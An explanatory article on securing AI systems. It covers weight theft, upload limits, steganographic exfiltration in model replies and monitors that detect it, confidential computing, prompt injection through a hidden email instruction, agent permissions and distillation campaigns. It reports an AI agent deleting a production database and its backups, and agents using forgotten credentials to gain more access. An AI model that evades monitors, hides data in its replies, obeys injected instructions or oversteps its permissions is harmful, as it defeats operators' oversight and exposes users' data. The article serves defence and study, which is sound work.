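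SANS published its analysis of the intrusion while OpenAI was still investigating, and later figures weaken one of its reassurances. SANS said that the strongest models solved only about 10% to 20% of tasks on tests like the one the agents were taking. OpenAI has since reported that 198 of the 898 tasks in its test had never been solved, so at least one attempt had succeeded on each of the other 700. Those figures don't give the success rate of a single model, but they make unknown flaws a more pressing problem than SANS suggested. Even a company that applies every known fix and grants only necessary permissions can't rule out a flaw in the software that enforces those permissions.

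The law office's software supplier should start with the SANS list. Removing a broad grant or putting an expiry date on a key takes little work and would have made a difference at several points in this attack. The extra layers that OpenAI describes take more work, because someone has to run and test each of them. They make the most sense for companies that execute code or open complex files from strangers, as Hugging Face does with every uploaded dataset.

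## Why model weights need more than baseline controls

Hugging Face could replace its credentials to shut out an intruder who held them, because a credential works only while a server accepts it. A company can't revoke model weights this way once someone has copied them. The thief can run the weights on other GPUs without ever contacting the company again, and replacing the encryption key protects only the copies the company still holds.

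The thief also avoids the cost of training, which is most of the expense. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a thief could process the law office's 8,000-token contract for under four cents. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. According to RAND, at least one model, and arguably two, leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of its time.

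Weights that serve customers all day can't stay locked in a vault like a rarely used secret. NSA and its partners advise operators to keep weight storage in a separate zone and disable any communication hardware it doesn't need. But every running copy of the model server must still hold the weights in GPU memory, normally unencrypted, because the GPU calculates with the actual numbers. A service with 50 copies has 50 places, besides the storage, where an intruder who controls the server can read the weights without a storage key.

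None of this applies to a model that anyone can download, and RAND leaves such models out. The law office's supplier has no secret weights to protect if it runs an open model unchanged. But if it trains that model further on clients' contracts, the new weights are private, and Google Cloud lists models trained on sensitive data among those whose weights need protection.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels based on the attackers each level should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

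| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Least privilege through a few broad roles; software updates within two weeks, or a month for difficult systems |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Frequent removal of unneeded permissions; production patches within 21 days; password rotation every several months; weights only on servers |
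| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights; access only through interfaces that make copying hard; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated weight storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

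Least privilege, patching and credential rotation appear by SL2, while isolation built specifically around the weights begins at SL3. An operator could do the first three very well and still be vulnerable to an employee who is allowed to use the weights, because SL2 doesn't cover insiders. Many operators fall short even of the lower levels. Verizon found a median patching time of 43 days, which is longer than the month SL1 allows for difficult systems.

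RAND calls its lists a starting point, not a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, but others called reducing access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

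### Work on the highest level

In a 2024 report, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A later essay by some of the same authors, published by the US think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to achieve it.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed plan so far. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit whose technical group includes security engineers from AI laboratories. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

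In this design, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only signed, approved software may run. The enclaves are part of a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Anyone moving data out of an enclave beyond its limit must carry it on encrypted disks. According to the draft, this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

A network without outside connections can't serve the law office. The 2026 draft is written mainly for a laboratory whose models do most of its AI research, so using a model internally is worth more to it than selling access. RAND had already said that serving customers at SL5 would need more research, and proposed special hardware that holds a model and exposes only a narrow interface. The draft doesn't settle how to serve customers at that level.

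Laboratories also have to protect the techniques behind a model, not only its weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to these techniques and finds 44 ways to steal them. An employee can pass on some techniques in a short conversation, but could not pass on a terabyte of weights that way.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The size of the weights gives defenders an advantage that they don't have with passwords or emails. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that a company might cap the total data leaving its inference servers so tightly that even an attacker in full control of them couldn't get the weights out. The time needed is the size of the file in bits divided by the permitted rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits:

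| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion needed less than 13 hours to get from one pod to administrative access. An attacker that fast, with a gigabit connection, could copy the weights before a security team had met. At 1 megabit per second, copying them would take three months, which gives the team time to notice.

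Text replies are small enough to fit under a low outbound limit. A token of English is about four characters, or 32 bits, so 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens per second, minus some overhead for encryption and addressing. That is about 60 contract summaries of 500 tokens every second. The contracts are much longer, but they are inbound traffic and don't count against the limit.

The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all servers. If 100 machines are each allowed to send 1 megabit per second, an intruder who controls them all can take a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in 22 hours. It also has to be enforced by equipment that the servers can't reconfigure, since an intruder with full rights on a machine can switch off any software limit. Thiergart and colleagues therefore ask for a hardware cap, which works even if nobody detects the theft.

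Large services have a much smaller margin. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a forum post, estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. A limit just high enough for the replies would therefore delay a thief by only one day. A commenter reasonably objected that people would notice if every request failed for 24 hours. A thief who has to leave normal traffic alone can use only the spare capacity. With a limit 20% above average demand, that is 0.2 terabytes a day, so the theft takes five days.

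The operator can gain more time by compressing replies before they cross the boundary and decompressing them outside. If compression shrinks the text to a quarter of its size, the operator can also cut the limit to a quarter, which extends the five days to 20. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending only a model's final results, without its intermediate reasoning.

Limiting outbound data depends on the weights being much larger than the output that has to leave, as the SL5 draft acknowledges, so it suits a large text model better than a small one or a service that generates video. The limit also has to cover backups, monitoring data and transfers between sites, or a thief can use them instead. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and severely harm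 the service.

### Thieves can compress too

The calculation uses the size of the file on the server, but a thief can compress the file before sending it out. Operators already compress weights to save GPU memory, for example by storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16. They can't compress them much further, because the GPU has to unpack the numbers quickly for every token and the model has to keep working well.

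A thief has neither constraint during the transfer. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that compression methods that are very slow to unpack can make the files much smaller, and that the thief can recover the model with further training. It concludes that thefts that would have taken months may become feasible in days. For example, if a thief could reduce 16 bits per weight to one, the 93-day transfer at 1 megabit per second would take about six days.

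An operator should therefore base the limit on the smallest useful copy of the model. That size is uncertain and will probably fall as compression improves, so the limit needs regular review.

The paper favours forensic watermarking among the defences it measures. The developer hides a pattern in the weights by changing them slightly, then looks for that pattern in a suspected copy. This helps in court or when tracing a leak, but the thief can still run the model.

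### Weights hidden in ordinary replies

An intruder who controls the model server can also send data out by hiding it in normal replies, which is called steganography. When the model summarises a lease, "contract" and "agreement" may fit equally well at some point. The intruder's program could choose "contract" to send a 0 and "agreement" to send a 1, and an accomplice with a customer account could collect the replies and read the bits. A filter for strange text wouldn't catch this, because each reply reads normally.

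*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence that relies on how servers pick words at random. A common method gives each candidate word a score, adds a number derived from a secret starting value (the seed), and picks the word with the highest total. If "contract" scores 2.0 plus 0.1 from the seed, and "agreement" scores 1.9 plus 0.4, then "agreement" should win by 2.3 to 2.1. A second, trusted server with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation and detect that something is wrong if the customer received "contract".

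Checking a reply is typically three to ten times faster than generating it, according to Rinberg and colleagues, because the trusted server already has the whole reply and can process its tokens together. However, honest servers also produce mismatches. Rounding differs slightly between machines and between library versions, which can reverse the order of two nearly equal totals. The detector has to tolerate these reversals, so a careful thief can pass off deliberate mismatches as rounding differences.

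For one model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculate that their method limits a thief to less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity. For a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of daily traffic, the method extends the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. They put the false-alarm rate below 1% in the summary and at 0.01% in their list of results. A rate of 1% per token would produce an average of five false flags in a 500-token reply, while 0.01% would produce one in every 20 such replies.

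#### Adding up weak evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) found that the 2025 method works poorly as a simple alarm. This follow-up tested it on series of 250 replies, raising an alarm at the first token the method classed as dangerous. The method missed every series from an attacker who didn't know the seed and raised an alarm on nearly every honest series. The 2025 paper doesn't specify how to combine tokens over time, so this alarm rule is only one possible reading of it. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

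The new method collects evidence across replies. It looks for replies in which the server returned the wrong token even though the right one had a clear lead, which rounding seldom explains. Suppose honest replies do this at most 10% of the time. The monitor starts with a score of 1. In a simplified version with the largest permitted steps, it multiplies the score by 5.5 after each suspicious reply and by 0.5 after each normal one. On honest traffic the average factor is then at most

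0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set their alarm at 200 and allow another 0.5% for errors in estimating the honest rate, which limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%.

The monitor caught the attacker who lacked the seed in all 1,000 simulated series for each of four models, usually within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can calculate which choices are nearly tied and send bits only through those. On one model, such an attacker sent 0.03 bits per token and stayed undetected for all 250 replies.

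At that rate, one terabyte takes about 263 trillion tokens. A service that produces a terabyte of text a day would need nearly three years to send that many, by which time the model may have lost most of its value. If the thief first compresses the weights sixteenfold, the time falls to about 66 days. A 40-character API key takes only about 10,500 tokens, or 21 replies of 500 tokens. The method therefore makes stealing a whole model slow but does little to protect a credential in the server's memory.

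The false-alarm guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those in the calibration. Since vLLM changes about 20 times a day, an operator who patches promptly also has to recalibrate often. The operator should also keep the seeds away from the model server if possible, because an attacker who has them won't be caught within minutes.

### Carrying the weights out

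Network limits don't stop someone from carrying weights out on a portable drive, which can easily hold a terabyte. RAND's SL3 includes regular searches for unauthorised devices, SL4 bans devices near the weight storage, and SL5 requires supervision of everyone who enters. Thiergart and colleagues propose housing the equipment in buildings constructed like government facilities for classified information, with double doors that stop one person from following another in.

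The SL5 draft uses encrypted disks for large transfers, and these disks could be stolen. A stolen disk can't be read without its key, so the operator should send the key separately and record each disk's arrival.

Thieves may not need to enter a data centre to steal model weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the head of the SL5 Task Force said that AI laboratories sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. RAND rules this out from SL2 upwards. Limiting a data centre's outgoing traffic does little to protect the weights until the operator has found and deleted such copies.

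### Confidential computing, step by step

Confidential computing tries to shield the weights from the machine's own operating system and from the cloud provider's staff. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that it was the next important step for weight security, though they judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. For a model server with a GPU, it works roughly like this:

1. The operator encrypts the weights and puts the key in a key service, together with a list of the software versions that may have it.
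2. The machine starts a protected virtual machine. The processor computes a hash of the software it loads and signs the result with a key built into the chip. The GPU signs a similar report about its own state.
3. The virtual machine sends both reports to the key service. The service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the hashes with its list. This check is attestation.
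4. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weight key so that only this virtual machine can read it, and sends it.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted connection. The GPU blocks the host from reading them.

A thief who copies the storage bucket or controls the host's operating system then gets only encrypted data. Google Cloud also offers GKE Hypercluster, a version for customers with strict requirements. Google says Hypercluster can prove cryptographically that Google itself can't inspect their data.

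Protection of this kind slows the system somewhat. Shi and colleagues measured an overhead of at most 7% for GIFT with confidential computing, or at most 10.7% with speculative decoding. Both figures include GIFT's own checks, so confidential computing alone should add less. The overhead is higher with speculative decoding mainly because data moves between CPU and GPU more often, and each transfer needs encryption. At 7% overhead, an operator with 100 busy GPUs needs about eight more to serve the same traffic.

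### What attestation doesn't prove

Attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still have a flaw. If an outsider takes over an approved version of vLLM through a malicious image, their code runs inside the protected memory and can read the decrypted weights. The Google Cloud warning mentioned earlier about application-level exploits covers this case and applies equally to authorised users with access to the node.

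Patching and attestation can support each other. When a flaw becomes known, the operator can remove the affected version from the key service's list of approved versions, and any server that restarts with that version no longer gets the key. Servers already running it keep the weights in memory, so the operator has to shut them down.

Physical attacks are a second gap. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing under $1,000, placed between a server's memory modules and its main board. They recovered secret keys from both Intel's and AMD's confidential-computing systems, including keys that sign attestation reports. An attacker with a signing key can make an unprotected machine look genuine, and the key service will then send it the weight key. Installing the device requires physical access to the server. A data centre technician could do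 it, and cloud customers often buy confidential computing to protect themselves against such insiders.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, commercial accelerators' threat models exclude physical attacks, so manufacturers don't promise to stop them. Memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs also depends partly on the CPU's protected environment, which means a compromised CPU can expose the GPU. The SL5 draft asks for accelerators that control access to their own memory, encrypt the links between chips and detect tampering, possibly erasing sensitive data in response. The draft also notes that current accelerators can't stop an attacker from combining several approved operations into one that leaks data. New chips take years to design, so laboratories that want these features by 2028 have to press their suppliers now.

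### What laboratories promise and what outsiders can check

Anthropic has publicly gone further than other companies in limiting outgoing data. Rinberg writes that it has adopted upload limits to prevent weight theft. In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary limits and a requirement that two people approve access to weights. It aimed these measures mainly at sophisticated criminals, not at states that specifically target the company. It hasn't published the limit, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation above with real numbers.

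OpenAI's published commitments, described earlier, centre on approvals, access reviews and limits on the rate of access. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels based on RAND's for models with certain dangerous capabilities, but offers them as advice to the whole industry. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft. The draft states that being named in it doesn't imply endorsement, so it doesn't commit either company to anything.

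The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific about weights. Companies sign it voluntarily, and its security chapter covers the most capable models. Each signatory sets its own security goal, which must cover at least insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This minimum is close to RAND's SL3. The code's measures include keeping a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, encrypting weights in storage and transit, decrypting them only into temporary memory for legitimate use, and using confidential computing where the signatory's security goal calls for it. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives. A model is exempt if anyone can download a more capable one.

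Signatories report their measures to the EU's AI Office, but the public sees at most a summary with sensitive details removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full description would help attackers, but it also means customers and researchers have to guess how secure a laboratory is. The head of the SL5 Task Force said in the same talk that the current position was "not publicly stated anywhere", then gave a personal estimate.

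An independent inspector could learn more without publishing anything sensitive. RAND's SL4 includes tests in which people try to steal the weights, and an inspector could watch one or try to send data faster than the stated limit. Attestation reports could show which software a server runs. None of these checks can rule out a forgotten copy on a machine that nobody showed the inspector, so the EU code's register of devices may be the most useful document to ask for first.

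## When a permitted request causes the harm

The four controls determine which people and programs may act on which systems, but they don't check what a request means. An operator can grant narrow permissions, patch every server and guard the weights well, and still lose something valuable to a request that every check correctly allowed. For example, someone can hide instructions in text that a model reads on another person's behalf, or a customer with a valid account can collect enough replies to copy the model's abilities.

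### An email with instructions in it

Suppose the law office's software supplier adds an assistant that can read a lawyer's mail and send messages in her name. One morning she asks it to go through her new mail and answer anything routine. One message, from an address she has never seen, looks like a conference invitation. Further down, in white letters on a white background, is a request to forward the latest draft of the purchase contract to an outside address. If the model treats that line as part of its task, the system goes through these steps:

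| Step | What the system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the new messages | The assistant's token covers reading this lawyer's mail | Allowed |
| Search older mail for the draft | The same token covers the whole mailbox | Allowed |
| Send the draft to the outside address | The token covers sending mail in her name | Allowed |
| Pass the message to the mail server | The mail server is on the egress allow list | Allowed |

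The attacker didn't log in, steal a token or break out of a container. Short token lifetimes don't help, because the whole sequence takes a few seconds.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a website's form field, such as the one for a name. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why this remedy doesn't work for prompt injection. A language model receives the supplier's instructions, the lawyer's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. Nothing in the model firmly separates instructions from data.

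Developers can mark the email as data, or train the model to give less weight to instructions in such passages. David C says marking makes attacks harder, but thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can keep rewording their requests.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this failure a confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. In the classic example, a compiler on a shared computer had permission to update the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

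The compiler's programmers could fix this by making it use the user's own permissions to open any file the user names. The assistant is harder to fix because its decision to forward the draft depends on a mix of text from different people, and no line of code shows whose request it is carrying out. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that an injection will succeed and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. In the law office, the attacker could read the whole mailbox and write to anyone in the lawyer's name. David C says the task may not suit a language model if the organisation can't accept the remaining risk.

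He also recommends a rule from an online discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't search the lawyer's mailbox, so once the assistant has opened an email from a stranger, it can't either.

This rule stops the attack, but it also stops a lot of legitimate work. If a client writes "please send me the latest draft", the assistant can't fetch it, because the client has no access to the mailbox. The lawyer has to find the draft herself or approve the search, which is the kind of chore she wanted the assistant to handle.

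### Permissions for one person and one task

A less drastic approach is to give the assistant only what the current task needs. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from those that do a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets is the first kind. It runs under its own identity, can read the ticket queue and can change only labels and routing.

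The law office's assistant belongs to the second kind. Thakker would still give it its own identity, but each of its requests would also carry the lawyer's. The assistant could then do only what both of them may do, and the logs would show both names. If the supplier also limits the token to the task, the rule becomes

allowed actions = agent's permissions ∩ lawyer's permissions ∩ task's permissions,

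where ∩ means that an action must be in all three sets.

Suppose the lawyer has 40 clients and asks for help with one client's mail. If the assistant's token covers only that client's messages, an injected instruction can't reach the other 39 clients' mail. The supplier can also restrict outgoing mail to addresses already in the client's file. This blocks the message to the stranger, but the opposing lawyer's address is in the file too, because the two offices exchange drafts every week. If he hides an instruction in one of his emails, the assistant can still send him the client's private notes without exceeding its permissions.

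NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes a common pattern in which users instead give an agent their own password. It also warns about agents that run under the user's account on a laptop, because they can do everything the user can and nobody can tell their actions from the user's. If the lawyer's assistant logs in as her and sends the draft to a stranger, the record shows that she sent it.

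### Keeping the token away from the model

If a model can see an access token, an injected instruction can make the model reveal it. A broker, also called a credential proxy, prevents this. The model requests an action, such as reading a message, and the broker attaches a short-lived credential when it forwards the request to the mail service. The credential never appears in the model's input, so the model can't copy it into a reply.

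Thakker points out that the broker can become a confused deputy too. If it attaches the credential to whatever the assistant requests, it will send the draft to the stranger just as it would send a routine answer to a client. The broker therefore needs its own rules about destinations and permissions. Thakker also warns against running the secret store on the same machine as the agent, and against sharing one credential among all agents behind the broker, because then no one can tell from the logs which agent acted.

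The rules work best if ordinary code applies them. A program that compares a recipient's address with a list gives the same result however persuasive the email is. A second language model that judges whether the request seems reasonable may be vulnerable to the same attack as the first.

### Separating the right to read from the right to send

An injected instruction does the most damage when one model can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages. The supplier can split this work between two models. The first reads incoming mail but can't use any tools. The second can use tools but never receives the mail, only fixed fields from the first, such as a client number and one of five types of request. It doesn't receive a free-text summary, because that could contain the attacker's instruction.

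David C cites a more flexible version of this design, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. A model that sees only the user's request writes a short program for the task. A second model, without tools, extracts details from untrusted text when the program needs them. The software that runs the program records where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every action. The stranger's email can supply a date or a name, but it can't add a step that forwards the contract.

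In 2025 tests on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as managing mail and making bank payments, the protected system completed 77% of tasks with a provable guarantee of security, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. The protected system therefore completed about a twelfth fewer tasks, which seems an acceptable loss for a law office.

The guarantee covers an agent's actions and where data flows, so an email can still make the assistant summarise it wrongly. Someone also has to write the rules, and a rule that permits sending contract drafts to the other side's lawyer also permits sending the wrong one. The design suits some requests poorly. If the lawyer says "do whatever the client's email asks", the model can't write the whole program before anyone has read the email.

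### Approval and sandboxes

The supplier can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo. Thakker suggests that an agent working on infrastructure may propose and test a change, but that applying it should require a separate permission and the same review as a human engineer's work.

IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* reports that in May an AI agent at PocketOS, a software company for car businesses, ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said that the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without confirmation. Nobody had attacked the agent, but its permissions were broad enough for an ordinary mistake to do this damage. A confirmation step or a backup that the agent couldn't reach would have helped whether the cause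 was a mistake or an attack.

Approval becomes less useful the more often a system asks for it. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. If an assistant asks before each of 50 routine replies a day, the lawyer will soon approve them without reading. If it asks only before sending an attachment to a new address, she may see two requests a day and read them properly. The request should show the real recipient and file, taken directly from the outgoing message. If the model writes the description, an injected instruction can make it misleading.

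Some assistants also write and run code, for example to compare two versions of a contract. The sandboxes described earlier keep such code away from the host and other workloads, but they don't by themselves stop it from sending out the contract. Thakker's interview covers two easily missed routes, package installs and web addresses. A program can put a client's name into the address of a page it requests, and the site's owner can then read the name in the server's logs. For a contract comparison, the simplest solution is a sandbox with no network connection and the necessary packages already installed.

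None of these measures detects an attack in progress, so David C also recommends logging what the model reads, what it writes and which tools it calls. An attacker often needs several attempts, so a series of refused tool calls can reveal the attack before it succeeds. The law office's logs would contain clients' confidential text, so they would need protection as strict as the mailbox's.

### Why an agent's permissions are hard to fix in advance

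Unlike a model server, an agent gets a broad instruction and works out the steps as it goes. An agent asked to prepare a company sale for signing might read the contract, find that a shareholder's name has changed, check the company register and then search old correspondence for an explanation. The supplier would have to foresee that search to grant the right permission, and an agent that meets a different obstacle will need a different permission.

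Granting an agent every permission it might need brings back the broad roles that least privilege is meant to remove. NIST warns that agents may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected. Even with strict permissions, an agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access, as OpenAI's agents did repeatedly in July.

Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Reading the client's file is safe if the agent can't send anything out, and sending mail is fairly safe if it can't read anything private. With 20 tools there are 190 pairs to consider, and some risks appear only when an agent combines three or more.

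Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put questions like these to industry in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, one issue is whether access policies should adapt in real time as an agent's work changes. An adaptive policy would solve the problem of the shareholder's name, since the agent could ask for access to old correspondence when it needed it. But an injected instruction can also make an agent ask for more access and give a plausible reason. To adapt safely, a policy has to rely on facts the model can't alter, such as which client the lawyer chose when she started the task.

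### What NIST and other agencies propose

On 27 October 2026, NIST published ten principles for managing agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under these principles, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A person should step in when the stakes are high, and the organisation should keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent can't change.

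The principles also separate what an agent may do from what it tries to do, which matters most for prompt injection. NIST says that stopping a confused deputy takes a combination of properly delegated authority, least privilege, policies kept outside the agent and access decisions that don't depend on a model's judgement.

Parts of this already exist. NIST points to SPIFFE for identity, and to OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another on a user's behalf. An ordinary OAuth permission might be as broad as "send mail". An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe something narrower, such as sending one particular file to one address. A proposal called Transaction Tokens is meant to preserve those limits when one agent passes work to another, so that the second can't gain rights the first didn't have. DPoP ties a token to a private key,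 as is already done with certificates, so a copied token is useless on its own. On 15 September, NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and products don't yet satisfy every principle. The project, run by NIST's NCCoE, is due to end in a practice guide with worked examples. Biometric Update reports that the principles will guide laboratory demonstrations, but the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still describes a demonstration as one of several possible outcomes. Suppliers already building assistants therefore have no tested design to copy.

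In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises NIST, NSA and CISA for leaving identity and actions caused by prompt injection out of the separate practices they issued in October. Parnes is a security company executive with an interest in wider guidance, but the omission matters to an organisation trying to work out whether its agent acted on a user's request or an attacker's.

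Giving each assistant a unique identity and a traceable owner would help with that investigation, but it wouldn't have prevented the theft in the law office, because the assistant could still have sent the draft. The narrower authorisations do more to prevent such thefts, if someone can specify in advance which file should go to which person.

### Copying a model through its own API

A customer of an AI company can use the replies it pays for to train a competing model, a technique called distillation. The customer sends a large number of prompts to a strong model, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model can acquire much of the strong model's skill in the areas the prompts covered.

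The customer never touches the weight files, so the protections on those files don't apply. Limits on outgoing data don't help much either, because they have to let replies through. Sixteen million replies averaging 500 tokens each would come to 8 billion tokens, or about 32 gigabytes of text, which is about 3% of the size of a one-terabyte model.

AI companies also routinely distil their own models to make smaller ones. Whether distillation is authorised depends on who does it and why, and neither is visible in a request to solve a mathematics problem or draft a contract clause.

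In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described campaigns against Claude by the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning, the working notes that customers don't normally see. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the scale of that case and of another that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which Moonshot allegedly relayed its own customers' requests to Claude.

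| Disclosure | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September (ten days) | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September (mostly two days in July) | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

The three rows don't measure the same thing. OpenAI counted only requests that matched an extraction pattern, and it didn't say how many succeeded.

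NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named. The agencies say the six have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence linking the activity to people associated with Moonshot and isn't sure that all the accounts belonged to one group. Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*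 appeared. The American companies compete with the ones they accuse. The counts of accounts and requests are probably more reliable than the attribution, because they come from the companies' own logs.

### What rate limits and account checks achieve

In Anthropic's September case, each account sent fewer than six requests a day on average, so a limit of 100 a day would hardly have affected them. Sending all 30,000 daily requests under that limit would have taken at least 300 accounts, and the campaign had far more. A limit of ten a day would have required 3,000 accounts, still fewer than the campaign had, and would have made the service useless to the law office.

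A rate limit therefore mainly determines how many accounts a copier needs, and account checks determine how much each one costs. If an account costs $20 to open and keep, 3,000 of them cost $60,000, far less than the tens of millions of dollars RAND cites for training a leading model. Stricter identity checks can raise the cost per account, but they also deter honest customers.

The three agencies also want companies to look for patterns across accounts, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and personal subscriptions with as much traffic as a large business. According to the agencies, the campaigns get around this by spreading requests over cloud providers and resellers, automatically switching to another route when a company blocks one, and using services that hide who the real user is. The agencies therefore ask AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare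 what they see.

Some of the traffic may come from honest customers' accounts. In October, attackers broke into OpenCode, which manages developers' keys for AI services, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). Users then reported unexpected charges, and OpenCode described the incident as a large distillation attack.

Any such detector will also flag honest customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 5,000 of them belonging to copiers, and a detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers. Those customers could easily include a law office that joins and immediately submits 3,000 old contracts.

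This makes another of the agencies' recommendations risky. They advise companies to subtly alter replies to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. A law office on the list would then get worse summaries without knowing it, and might rely on one. Asking a suspected customer for proof of identity first, or slowing the account down, would do less harm if the suspicion is wrong. The agencies also report that copiers test reply quality to detect such countermeasures, so they may soon notice the alterations.

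OpenAI had more success protecting its models' hidden reasoning. It first saw the extraction attempts in early July and had stopped the campaign by 28 July, three days after the last large spike. It then closed a route to the hidden reasoning and added checks on replies that might expose it. Independent researchers found related weaknesses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but could no longer use them after the companies acknowledged their report. Developers could repair these flaws and keep the reasoning hidden because customers don't need it, but a company has to deliver the final answers to be paid.

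Blocking an account also doesn't recover the replies it has already collected, and a company's account checks don't apply to conversations that other people sell. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have bought logs of conversations from legitimate accounts. The original customer may have used the model normally, stayed within every limit and sold the transcript afterwards.
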